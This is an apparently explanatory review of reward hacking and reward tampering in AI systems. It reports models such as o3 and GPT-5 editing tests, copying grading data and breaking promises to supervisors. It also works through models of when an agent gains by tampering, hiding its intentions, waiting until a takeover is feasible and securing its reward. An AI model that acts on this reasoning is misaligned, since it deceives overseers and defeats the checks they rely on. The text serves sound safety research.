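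Training on many kinds of task might add to this pressure, because working out what the grader will check is useful across tasks, whereas a habit that helps with mazes doesn't help with writing a sonnet. Turner noted this possibility in 2022 and answered that such training selects equally hard for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. That answer holds only while the grader is accurate. Whenever the grader gives full marks to a bad solution, an agent that aims at the grader can outscore one that aims at the task, and training then reinforces aiming at the grader. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, calls it almost tautological that successful cheating strengthens the tendency to cheat, and cites training runs by Alibaba's Qwen team as evidence.

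Turner replies that such cheating is specification gaming. A model that hardcodes the expected answers to a set of tests has found an unintended way to pass them, which doesn't show that it values the number its training process records. He thinks people misread his thesis because "reward hacking" can mean either gaming a task or valuing reward itself. The distinction is sound, but it makes the thesis less reassuring about tampering than it may appear. A model could want to "solve the task" as its tests define it, rather than wanting clean code or a high number in a register. If this model rewrites a test so that broken code passes, it has changed the process that measures its success, though it may have no interest in the register. So even if Turner is right about reward optimisers, trained systems could still tamper with their sensors often.

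### What o3's training shows

The best evidence on whether training makes models focus more on the grader comes from several unreleased versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. OpenAI saved them during reinforcement learning meant only to improve capability, before any safety training.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) measured how often these versions reasoned about how they might be scored or watched. Such reasoning became more common in both alignment and capability tests, even where the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. But the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed in training stayed very low. This suggests that a model can learn to think about its grader without being rewarded much for defeating it, perhaps because such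 thinking also helps when the grader is accurate.

A model can think about its grader without being motivated by it. Turner lists several explanations for why a model might say "to get higher reward, I should do X". It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a pattern from its training text, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. It isn't possible to tell which from the words alone.

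In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how models' behavior changed when their beliefs about the grader changed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy read that the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and the other copy read the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, never how an AI behaved. If each copy then wrote code in the style it had read that the grader prefers, the difference between the copies measured how far the model sided with the grader over its developers.

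Højmark and colleagues set the two parties against each other because an earlier version of the test, with only one party's preference, had failed. Models that learned what one authority liked tended to assume that the others agreed. To check the new version, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The test mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four coding tests.

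Across four successive versions of o3 and 14 coding tests, the average preference for the grader over each of the other parties grew as training went on. The increase was clear in some tests and weak or uncertain in others. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

The most striking result came from a task that the model could finish only by using a tool it had to promise a supervisor not to use. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 24% of the time after reading the reverse. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

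This is good evidence that a model's beliefs about its grader can come to control its behaviour, and that their influence grew during at least one real training run. But the evidence comes from a single run, and the invented documents may have worked better for some parties than for others. The models' written reasoning mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, and later versions did so more than earlier ones. Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations along these lines, including that later versions are better at absorbing the documents, and found that none accounted for the trend. They also say that their method can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

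Other models may also represent their graders internally. Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, according to the model's system card, which Højmark and colleagues cite. Suppressing that representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. A policy need not represent reward, as the update rule shows, but some capable policies evidently represent something close to it and use it.

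### Turner's two predictions

Turner still predicts that nobody will train a system by reinforcement learning and have it turn into a reward optimizer spontaneously, and he has published the conditions under which he would count himself wrong. A peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication must show a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these:

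- Given a clear choice between more reward without the task and the task without more reward, it chooses the reward more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks.
- The behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by changing the reward function, altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task doesn't count.

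His other prediction, about the cause, fails only if the first one fails and researchers also trace the behaviour to reinforcement rather than to stories about AI. They could do this by replicating the result in a model that was never trained on text about AI, by showing that the behaviour persists after they reliably remove "AI behaving badly" stereotypes, or by producing a credible analysis that attributes it to reinforcement alone.

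The o3 results come close to some of these conditions but do not meet them all. In the promise-breaking task, the model that follows its grader also completes its assignment, so it does not have to choose between the reward and the task. In the coding-style tests, the program works whichever quotation marks the model uses. Neither task offers the choice that Turner specified, and the model does not interfere with the grader in either one.

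*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026) comes closer. It gives versions of o3 an instruction about which kind of number to output, together with a hint that the grader rewards the opposite kind. The late version followed the hint more often than either the early version or the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training. It did so even when the hint was written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read, which it decoded by reasoning alone. Explicitly telling the model that following the hint would be misaligned, or warning it that humans would review every case, didn't stop it entirely. The model sometimes dismissed the warning as a bluff.

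Here the model finally has to disobey its instructions to satisfy the grader. But the test is a single small puzzle, and outputting the wrong kind of number leaves the reward process intact. The model's motive is also disputed. One commenter argues that only a model seeking reward within the current episode would cheat so openly, since one with longer-term plans would avoid exposing itself. A researcher involved in the work replies that the motive can't be determined. The model had not yet had any safety training that would penalize open cheating, so a model with hidden long-term aims might have learned to act the same way.

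Attacks by agents on real computers don't settle the question either. Rogero writes that OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to cheat on their assigned tests when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. But those agents did not face a repeated choice between reward and task, so the incident gives no rate to compare with Turner's 70%.

None of these results meets the conditions of the first prediction, so the second stands too. Every version of o3 started from the same pretraining, so the trend across its training suggests that reinforcement adds something to what the model had read. Reinforcement could still have been amplifying a stereotype, however. The 70% threshold is also high. A system that chose reward over the task in a third of cases would not refute Turner's prediction, but it would still be a poor choice to trust with its own sensor.

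### Rats, drugs and the experience machine

Animals and people also learn partly from reward, and some have been able to trigger it directly. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported, in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain*, that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a pulse of current to certain parts of their brains. In a 1965 experiment by Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy, rats had a short daily session in which to choose between food and stimulation, and some chose stimulation until they starved.

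The rats had ordinary appetites for food, so having other wants evidently doesn't always protect a learner once it has tried the direct route to reward. This fits Turner's account, in which a learner that hits the button becomes more likely to hit it again. The experimenters had given the rats a simple action that delivered reward straight to the brain, and a policy rarely finds such an action for itself. The rats also couldn't foresee what the lever would do to them, so their behaviour is little evidence of how a learner with that foresight would act.

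Many people have good reason to think that heroin would be intensely rewarding, yet never try it. Turner cites them as evidence that a capable learner can understand an available reward and still decline it. He and Hibbard both explain that these people don't want to become someone who cares less about what they value now.

But somebody who wanted only a lifetime of pleasure might also refuse heroin, because it is illegal, expensive and dangerous. To tell whether people refuse it for these reasons or because they want more than pleasure, one would need a drug with no bad effects. Robert Nozick described something similar in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a machine that gives its user any experiences they like for life while they float in a tank. He expected people to refuse it because they want to do things, not merely to have the experience of doing them.

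Most people say they would refuse to enter an experience machine. Dan Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, found that 84% of the students he asked turned it down. But Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he said nothing about their real life, 46% chose to stay, compared with 87% when he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail.

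If these people cared only about contact with reality, nearly all of them should have left, and if they cared only about experience, far more should have entered. Part of the apparent preference for reality seems to be a preference for the life one already has, which in an agent would favour whichever goal formed first. The answers are also hypothetical, and a pleasant experience may not be the same as the signal that drives learning in the brain. Turner himself says he doesn't know how the two are related, and he suspects that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

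Humans are still a useful counterexample to the claim that any capable learner shaped by reward will put reward first. Many people knowingly forgo some reward for the sake of something else. Humans are weaker evidence about what artificial training will produce, because evolution gave them drives and social instincts that no engineer has copied, and they have not been scored on millions of tasks by a grader whose mistakes they could exploit.

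## When tampering is worth its costs and risks

An agent that values the sensor's reading and knows how to falsify it might still leave the sensor alone. Whether tampering is its best choice depends on how much reward it could have earned without tampering but gives up to prepare, and on what happens if the attempt fails.

### A simple model

In a simple illustrative model, an agent has *H* steps left and earns *r* per step from honest work, where the highest possible reward per step is 1. To tamper, it must first spend *k* steps on preparation that earns nothing. The attempt succeeds with probability *q*. If it succeeds, the agent gets 1 at every remaining step, and if it fails, people switch the agent off and it gets 0.

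Honest work is worth *rH* in total, so tampering pays when

*q*(*H* − *k*) > *rH*

With 100 steps of preparation, the agent needs these chances of success:

| Steps left, *H* | Honest reward, *r* | Tampering pays if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | never pays |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | never pays |

In the second row, an agent that was certain to succeed would receive a reward of 1 per step for 900 steps, the same total as it would get by working honestly. A longer horizon makes preparation a smaller share of the total, but the required probability of success never falls below *r*. *r* is also the switching point for Ring and Orseau's delusion box if honest work yields the same reward with or without a box. An agent that can get 0.9 per step honestly won't accept more than a 10% risk of shutdown, however long it expects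 to run.

Whether tampering is worthwhile depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. If people respond by repairing the sensor and sending the agent back to work at its old reward, the threshold in the first row drops from 0.56 to 0.11, and in the fourth row from 0.91 to 0.09. Some tampering might carry no penalty. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to generate more "likes". If so, this tampering requires no separate preparation, and nobody switches the algorithms off for it.

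### How capability changes the balance

Everitt and colleagues expect reward tampering to become more common as agents become more capable. In the model, though, capability raises *r* as well as raising *q* and lowering *k*. These three agents are hypothetical:

| Agent | *r* | *q* | *k* | Work or tamper, 1,000 steps | Work or tamper, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.1 | 500 | 300 or 50 | 3,000 or 950 |
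| Middling | 0.6 | 0.8 | 200 | 600 or 640 | 6,000 or 7,840 |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.99 | 100 | 950 or 891 | 9,500 or 9,801 |

Over 1,000 steps, only the middling agent gains by tampering. The strong agent already does its job so well that it has little left to gain. Over 10,000 steps, the strong agent tampers too and gets about 3% more reward.

Other numbers would give other patterns, and the kind of task probably matters most. If a task is impossible, or the judge marks good work down at random, extra skill can't raise *r* much but can still raise *q*, and an agent whose task is impossible has almost nothing to lose by tampering.

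The success probability also depends on how long the tampering has to last, which is why Cohen considers small-scale tampering a poor plan. If people discover an easy hack after *d* steps, the agent gets a total reward of at most *d* from it. An agent with 1,000 steps left and an honest reward of 0.5 per step would need 500 undetected steps to break even. For a far-sighted agent, tampering is worthwhile only if it can go unnoticed for a long time or survive people's response. Surviving that response might require taking over the world. A host of Hear This Idea pointed out that large groups of people have tried this and failed, and Cohen agreed that it is hard.

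### Reward ceilings and shared sensors

If honest work already earns 1 at every step, an agent can't gain by tampering at any *q*. Designers could move towards this by squeezing all honest rewards into the range from 0.9 to 1 and keeping 0 for an agent they have switched off. Work that used to earn 0.5 would then earn 0.95, and an agent would tamper only if its chance of success were above 95%.

An agent has less to gain from tampering if it already receives close to the maximum reward for honest work. If this shrinks the differences in reward between honest plans to a tenth of their size, a perfect planner would still rank those plans in the same order, but a real learning algorithm would have to detect the smaller differences. The maximum also has to hold after tampering. If an agent can write a million into the register that stores its reward, and values that a million times as much as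 a 1, high rewards for honest work won't restrain it.

An agent may also need its sensor for other things. Tape on the diamond robot's lens blocks the robot's view, and could hide a person coming to remove the tape. Suppose that tampering blinds an agent, and that a blind agent has a 1 in 300 chance at each step of losing its reward for good. Let *H* be 1,000, *k* 100, *r* 0.5 and *q* 0.9. Tampering would be worth 810 to an agent that could still see afterwards, but about 257 to one that it blinded. The second agent would do better to work honestly for a reward of 500. A longer horizon now favours honest work, because the expected reward from tampering can't exceed 270 however many steps remain.

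This restraint disappears when the sensor that measures success is separate from the ones the agent needs for its work. A coding agent whose success depends on a test suite can rewrite the tests and still read the program's real error messages, so it loses no information it needs. A capable robot could also install a second camera before taping over the first, so a shared sensor would only add some steps to *k*.

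### Short episodes

Designers have the most direct control over the horizon. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a design based on limiting it, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). The agent chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and types back text and a reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

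The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode ends. By then, all the rewards the agent cares about are fixed. In the model's terms, *k* is larger than *H* for every plan to gain power outside the room, however well the agent plans. The agent can still become very capable because it can learn from all its past episodes while caring about the reward from only one, as Cohen explained on Hear This Idea.

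However, the agent also has to *believe* that outside events can't affect its reward. It might suspect that the value in a certain memory cell is what counts. It might then trick the operator into leaving the cell open to change, by getting them to start a process after they leave that alters it. As with the box and the camera, past rewards can't rule out this suspicion if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

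The paper proposes giving the agent a prior that penalises hypotheses for the memory they use *during* an episode. A hypothesis that needs *ℓ* cells of memory gets a weight proportional to β to the power *ℓ*, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, twenty extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a million. An accurate hypothesis needs to track only the room during an episode and can update the rest of the world between episodes, so one that tracks outside events as they happen uses unnecessary memory and gets a lower weight.

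Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that as β approaches 0, so does the probability that the agent keeps returning to hypotheses on which its actions affect its reward through the outside world. They have to assume that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of this kind needs more memory than the truth does. In support, they found that successful agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments, but the analogy is loose. The proof also doesn't cover how long the agent takes to settle down or what it might try before then, and no real computer could run the algorithm.

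Inside the room, the operator is the sensor, and the design does not protect the operator's judgement. The agent benefits from giving convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. The paper accepts that the agent may deceive the operator, but argues that this deception isn't dangerous, so people can fix it by trial and error.

Short episodes can make minor tampering more attractive. Suppose an agent earns an honest reward of 0.5 per step, but can instantly fake a reward of 1 until people notice after 100 steps and shut it down. With 1,000 steps left, it would get 500 by staying honest and 100 by tampering. With 100 steps left, tampering would still yield 100, but honesty would yield only 50, and the shutdown would come too late to reduce the agent's reward.

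The agent might also lengthen the episode. Cohen worries about an agent that should care only about the next hour but can break the clock, so that the signal ending the hour never arrives. He would therefore base a safe horizon on how long breaking the clock might take, which could be much less time than seizing power would take.

### Decision rules that stop short of the maximum

A maximiser picks the best plan however small its advantage, so the strong agent in the table tampers for a 3% gain. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes an agent that doesn't fully maximise, called a *quantilizer*. It starts from a base distribution over plans, such as the plans a person might choose for the same job, ranks them by expected reward, and picks at random from the top 1%, say.

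Choosing at random from the best 1% of plans limits how often a quantilizer tampers. Suppose that one in a million of the plans in the base distribution involve tampering. Even if all of them rank in the best 1%, they make up only one in 10,000 of that group, so the quantilizer has at most a one in 10,000 chance of picking one. A maximiser with the same beliefs would tamper whenever tampering ranked first. Greater intelligence makes the quantilizer's ranking more accurate but does not change this limit.

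The limit depends on how rare tampering is in the base distribution. If one plan in a thousand involves tampering, the agent could tamper in up to 10% of its choices. Even at the one-in-10,000 limit, an agent making 10,000 independent choices could have a 63% chance of tampering at least once. Narrowing the slice to get better work raises the risk in proportion, until the agent behaves like a maximiser. A quantilizer also knowingly passes over better plans, so it isn't rational in the sense used here and doesn't refute the claim that rational agents tamper. It does show that someone could build a highly intelligent agent that rarely tampers.

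### Waiting until tampering is safe

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a far-sighted agent motivated by reward would delay tampering until it had a workable plan to take control, because it would realise that its operators might notice and switch it off. Until then, it would hide its intentions and might do its assigned work only to avoid suspicion.

With this kind of cover, the agent in the model earns *r* during its *k* steps of preparation. Tampering is then worth *rk* + *q*(*H* − *k*), which is more than *rH* whenever *q* is greater than *r*. The length of the preparation no longer matters, as long as it fits within the horizon. In the first table, an agent with 1,000 steps left and an honest reward of 0.9 could never gain by tampering. If it can prepare while it works, it gains whenever its chance of success is above 90%.

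The agent also has a reason to wait until tampering is more likely to succeed. Suppose it has 10,000 steps left, earns 0.5 per step honestly, and would succeed with probability 0.6 if it tampered now. Tampering now is worth 6,000. If another 1,000 steps of honest work would raise its chance of success to 0.99, waiting is worth 500 + 0.99 × 9,000 = 9,410. With a million steps left, raising the chance from 0.6 by just over one hundredth of a percentage point would justify the same delay.

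This makes good conduct under observation weak evidence for telling an honest agent from a patient tamperer, since both behave well when people are watching. It is still good evidence against agents that would tamper at once. Patient agents may also make mistakes. If each test has an independent 1% chance of exposing one, it has only a 37% chance of getting through a hundred tests. But a capable agent's mistakes might be much rarer, and an agent that recognises one test will probably recognise similar ones, so the tests may not be independent.

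An agent that waits risks being retrained or replaced by its developers, which the argument tends to leave out. Suppose an agent could enjoy 10,000 steps of reward after taking control but expects its developers to replace it after 500. If it earns 0.9 per step honestly, it can expect only 450 from good behaviour. If preparation takes 100 steps without reward, the agent would gamble on any chance of success above 4.5%. Such an agent might reveal itself with a reckless attempt, so frequent replacement could make good conduct more informative but also lead to more attempts.

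*Open Problems with Myopia* describes deception as giving up reward now for the sake of reward later, which suggests that an agent with a limited horizon wouldn't do it. An agent that cares only about a single episode has no reason to pass up a chance to cheat today to protect a bigger one next year, so its good behaviour in tests would be stronger evidence of how it will behave later. But developers would first have to know that its horizon is short, and training in short episodes doesn't guarantee that. For example, a network that learned from people might have picked up their habit of planning ahead.

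### Keeping the reward secure

Cohen expects an agent that controls its sensor and gets the maximum reward to keep acting to protect that reward. If the agent can raise its chance of maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, he expects it to do so, for instance by building a defence against comets.

The arithmetic supports him for an agent with that horizon. Cutting the risk from one in a million to one in ten million is worth 0.9 years of extra reward over a million years. For an agent that cares only about the next hour, the same improvement is worth about three thousandths of a second. Even that gain would be enough reason for a strict maximiser to act if acting had no downside. Cohen notes that people intuitively feel that using energy is bad, but that it is unclear how to build this into an agent. Subtracting a penalty for energy use from the reward wouldn't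 obviously help, since an agent that had seized control of its reward could remove the penalty.

This is why Cohen and Hutter expect such an agent to compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth. But securing its reward may not take that much. Cohen says that an agent almost certain of its reward would hesitate to do things nobody has done before, such as taking its own computer apart, because something might go wrong. The same caution applies to very large construction projects. If the remaining risk to its reward is one in a million, a defence system with a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster makes the agent worse off. It might stop at familiar precautions, such as spare parts and extra guards. Those could still take a great deal of energy, and people would still have lost control of the agent.

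### Capability without limit

Tampering is the better choice for an agent that can prepare under cover when its risk of failure, 1 − *q*, is smaller than the shortfall in its reward from working honestly, 1 − *r*. Greater capability can shrink both. So even if agents keep getting more capable forever and *q* approaches 1, perfect planning alone doesn't ensure that the risk falls below the shortfall. For example, an agent that would fail at tampering one time in a thousand, but loses only one part in 10,000 of its reward by working honestly, should keep working honestly.

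There is good reason to expect tampering to be worthwhile in the case that worries Cohen. An agent that earns its reward honestly depends on people, who may run out of money, change their minds or switch it off. Doing the job better can't remove those risks entirely, but taking control from people might. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* accordingly calls self-preservation combined with reward tampering the optimal strategy for maximising reward *if it is feasible*.

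Some of the risks of taking control may never shrink to zero. An agent can't rehearse a takeover in the real world, so its estimate of *q* would depend on its model of how people and machines would respond. Other AI systems might resist, and they could be improving just as quickly. Cohen doubts that this would help people much. He expects two equally advanced agents to cooperate, since most of what protects one agent's reward, such as a defence against comets, would also protect the other's. That seems plausible if both want only a secure reward. The argument is weaker for an agent with a world-based goal, because a false reading does not in itself advance that goal.

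The agent's time horizon also has to be long enough for tampering to be worthwhile. Preparation takes some time in the physical world, however fast the agent thinks, and a plan that takes a day is useless to an agent that cares only about the next hour. More intelligence doesn't by itself lengthen the horizon, but it may help the agent find a quicker plan or a way to stop the clock that measures the horizon.

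## Whether more capable systems exploit proxies more often

The comparison of costs and benefits assumed that the agent already knew how to falsify its sensor. A system can exploit a flaw in how its success is measured only if the flaw exists and the system finds it. Researchers can sometimes prove whether a flaw exists from the proxy and the environment, without knowing how skilled the agent is, but they have to run tests to learn whether a capable system will find and exploit it.

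### Proxies that cannot be exploited

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

*J*proxy(π′) > *J*proxy(π) and *J*true(π′) < *J*true(π)

Here *J* is the average total reward a policy earns. Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, meaning that switching policies to raise the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

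Suppose the diamond robot can end an episode with two, one or no diamonds in the goal area, and its designers value each diamond equally. Its program gives a reward of 1 for at least one diamond and 0 for none. If the robot has to pick one of these outcomes outright, this proxy is unhackable because it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, although it gives one diamond and two diamonds the same reward.

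A policy can also be random. One that brings two diamonds 60% of the time and none otherwise averages 1.2 diamonds and a reward of 0.6. A policy that always brings one diamond gets a reward of 1. Switching from the random policy to the reliable one raises the reward but lowers the average number of diamonds by 0.2, so allowing random policies makes the proxy hackable.

The designers could try giving partial credit, with a reward of 1 for two diamonds, *x* for one and 0 for none. This works only if *x* is exactly 0.5, which makes the reward half the number of diamonds. If *x* is 0.51, a policy that always brings one diamond earns 0.51. A policy that brings two diamonds 50.5% of the time and none otherwise earns an average of 0.505, but it brings an average of 1.01 diamonds. The first policy again earns more reward, although the designers prefer the second.

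Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for any environment with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all policies, including randomized ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The proof relies on average reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. In the example, the possible policies fill a triangle with the three outcomes at its corners, and policies with equal reward lie on parallel straight lines across it. If the proxy's lines run at a different angle from the true reward's, some small step within the triangle raises one reward and lowers the other. This remains true among policies that score close to the maximum, because those policies still fill a small region.

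For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies must not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The negative result is probably the relevant one for most trained networks, since their action probabilities can vary continuously.

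This falls far short of proving that capable agents exploit every imperfect proxy. When *x* is 0.51, the proxy is hackable, but a perfect maximiser would bring two diamonds every time, which is exactly what the designers want. No change of policy that raises this proxy could lose the designers more than 0.02 of a diamond, yet it counts as hackable under the definition, just like a proxy that rewards putting tape on the lens.

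*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts policies that would do a lot of good but score badly on the proxy, which an agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to find. For example, they say that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

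### Exploits found by blind search

Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020. In one, engineers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which was easier than lifting it. In another, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Neither behavior required an understanding of what the designers meant by stacking or walking.

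Blind search can even lead to tampering. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes experiments in which researchers evolved computer programs by varying them and keeping those with the best scores. One scoring function compared each program's output with the correct output stored in text files. One program deleted those files when it ran, and the scoring function then gave it and all its peers perfect scores. The researchers eventually got working programs by correcting their scoring functions or forbidding certain behaviour.

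So weak systems can exploit a proxy too, although skilled agents are far more likely to complete an exploit that takes many steps.

### Experiments with larger networks

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested how capability affects the exploitation of proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, the Atari game Riverraid, and insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes. They built nine flawed proxies, trained agents on them, and measured the true reward separately. To vary capability, they mainly changed the size of the agent's neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

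| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall? | Was there an abrupt shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
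| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Counts health risk but not the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

When the proxy was average speed, smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp instead. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway moved faster, but the people in the stopped car never got to work. At that size, the proxy reward rose sharply and the true reward dropped sharply, so a designer who had watched only the smaller networks would have had little warning.

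Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. When they rounded the traffic agent's accelerations less coarsely, the finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. More frequent COVID testing, which gave the COVID agent better information, tended to lower the true reward slightly. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy for smooth movement eventually reduced the true reward, although the table lists that proxy as harmless.

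The other Riverraid proxy gave the opposite result. It rewarded the agent for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's own score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they scored higher on both the proxy and the true reward. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game continued.

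These results are good evidence that greater capability can suddenly turn a harmless proxy into a harmful one. Often it doesn't, since four of the nine proxies caused no such drop. In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated even for agents that exploited the difference. But the flaws listed in the table are in what the proxies counted, and an agent could exploit them without interfering with the measurement. The COVID agent, for example, imposed restrictions early because its proxy left out the political damage they would cause.

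### Cheating rates in language models

Current language models usually have much more information about what people want from them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI models, reports that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, it cheated more than 43 times as often, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run.

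METR suggests several reasons for the difference. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the whole scoring function, the tasks may have been harder, and METR connected the model to its tools differently. These figures probably undercount cheating, because each of METR's two detection methods missed cases that the other caught.

The model often recognized that it was cheating. After it produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Humans who attempted the same tasks were paid more for better scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. METR adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and occasionally used them.

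A year later, cheating had become common enough to disrupt the measurement of capability itself. METR (2026) tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
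|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. It detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. Cheating rates are hard to plot against capability because successful cheating makes a model look more capable unless the testers catch it.

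Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one version of each task, they changed a single expected answer, and in the other they added a test that contradicted an existing test. They told models to follow the instructions and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that the model had broken the rules.

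When one expected answer in the tests was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which involves repairing real software projects, but on only 2.9% of 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. GPT-4.1 cheated successfully in only 13 cases across two ways of running those tasks.

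Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. Their benchmark counts only successful cheating. To pass two contradictory tests, a model has to do something like edit the tests or create an object that equals both expected answers, and a weak model might try this and fail. Part of the apparent increase may therefore come from greater skill at cheating rather than greater willingness to cheat.

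Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.1 also includes tests on impossible tasks, but Zhong and colleagues say it doesn't disclose how Anthropic built or scored them. That makes the results hard to compare with those from ImpossibleBench.

Exploit rates are lower when a model can succeed honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks in data processing, software and similar work, with shortcuts available. One task was to search a large log file for certain records, which took about eight steps. In one run, o3 instead found the answers in a file of grading data and copied them, which took two steps. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

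The samples were small, with 40 single tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks for each model. A model that cheated in 4% of runs would have about a 5% chance of not cheating in any of 75 runs. The 0% rate is therefore good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely used these shortcuts, but doesn't establish that it never would.

### What else changes the rate

A small change in the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. Zhong and colleagues tested this with contradictory tests:

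| Change | Tasks | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From loose instructions to the strictest | LiveCodeBench | 92% to 1% | Over 85% to 33% |
| Adding an option to stop and call for a human | SWE-bench | 54% to 9% | 49% to 12% |

Both figures in each pair come from the same models, so capability did not change. But instructions don't always work this well. On one RE-Bench task, METR added different warnings to the prompt and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling it to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists whose work had real consequences, though METR thinks o3 could probably tell that this was contrived. The option to call for a human also had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models.

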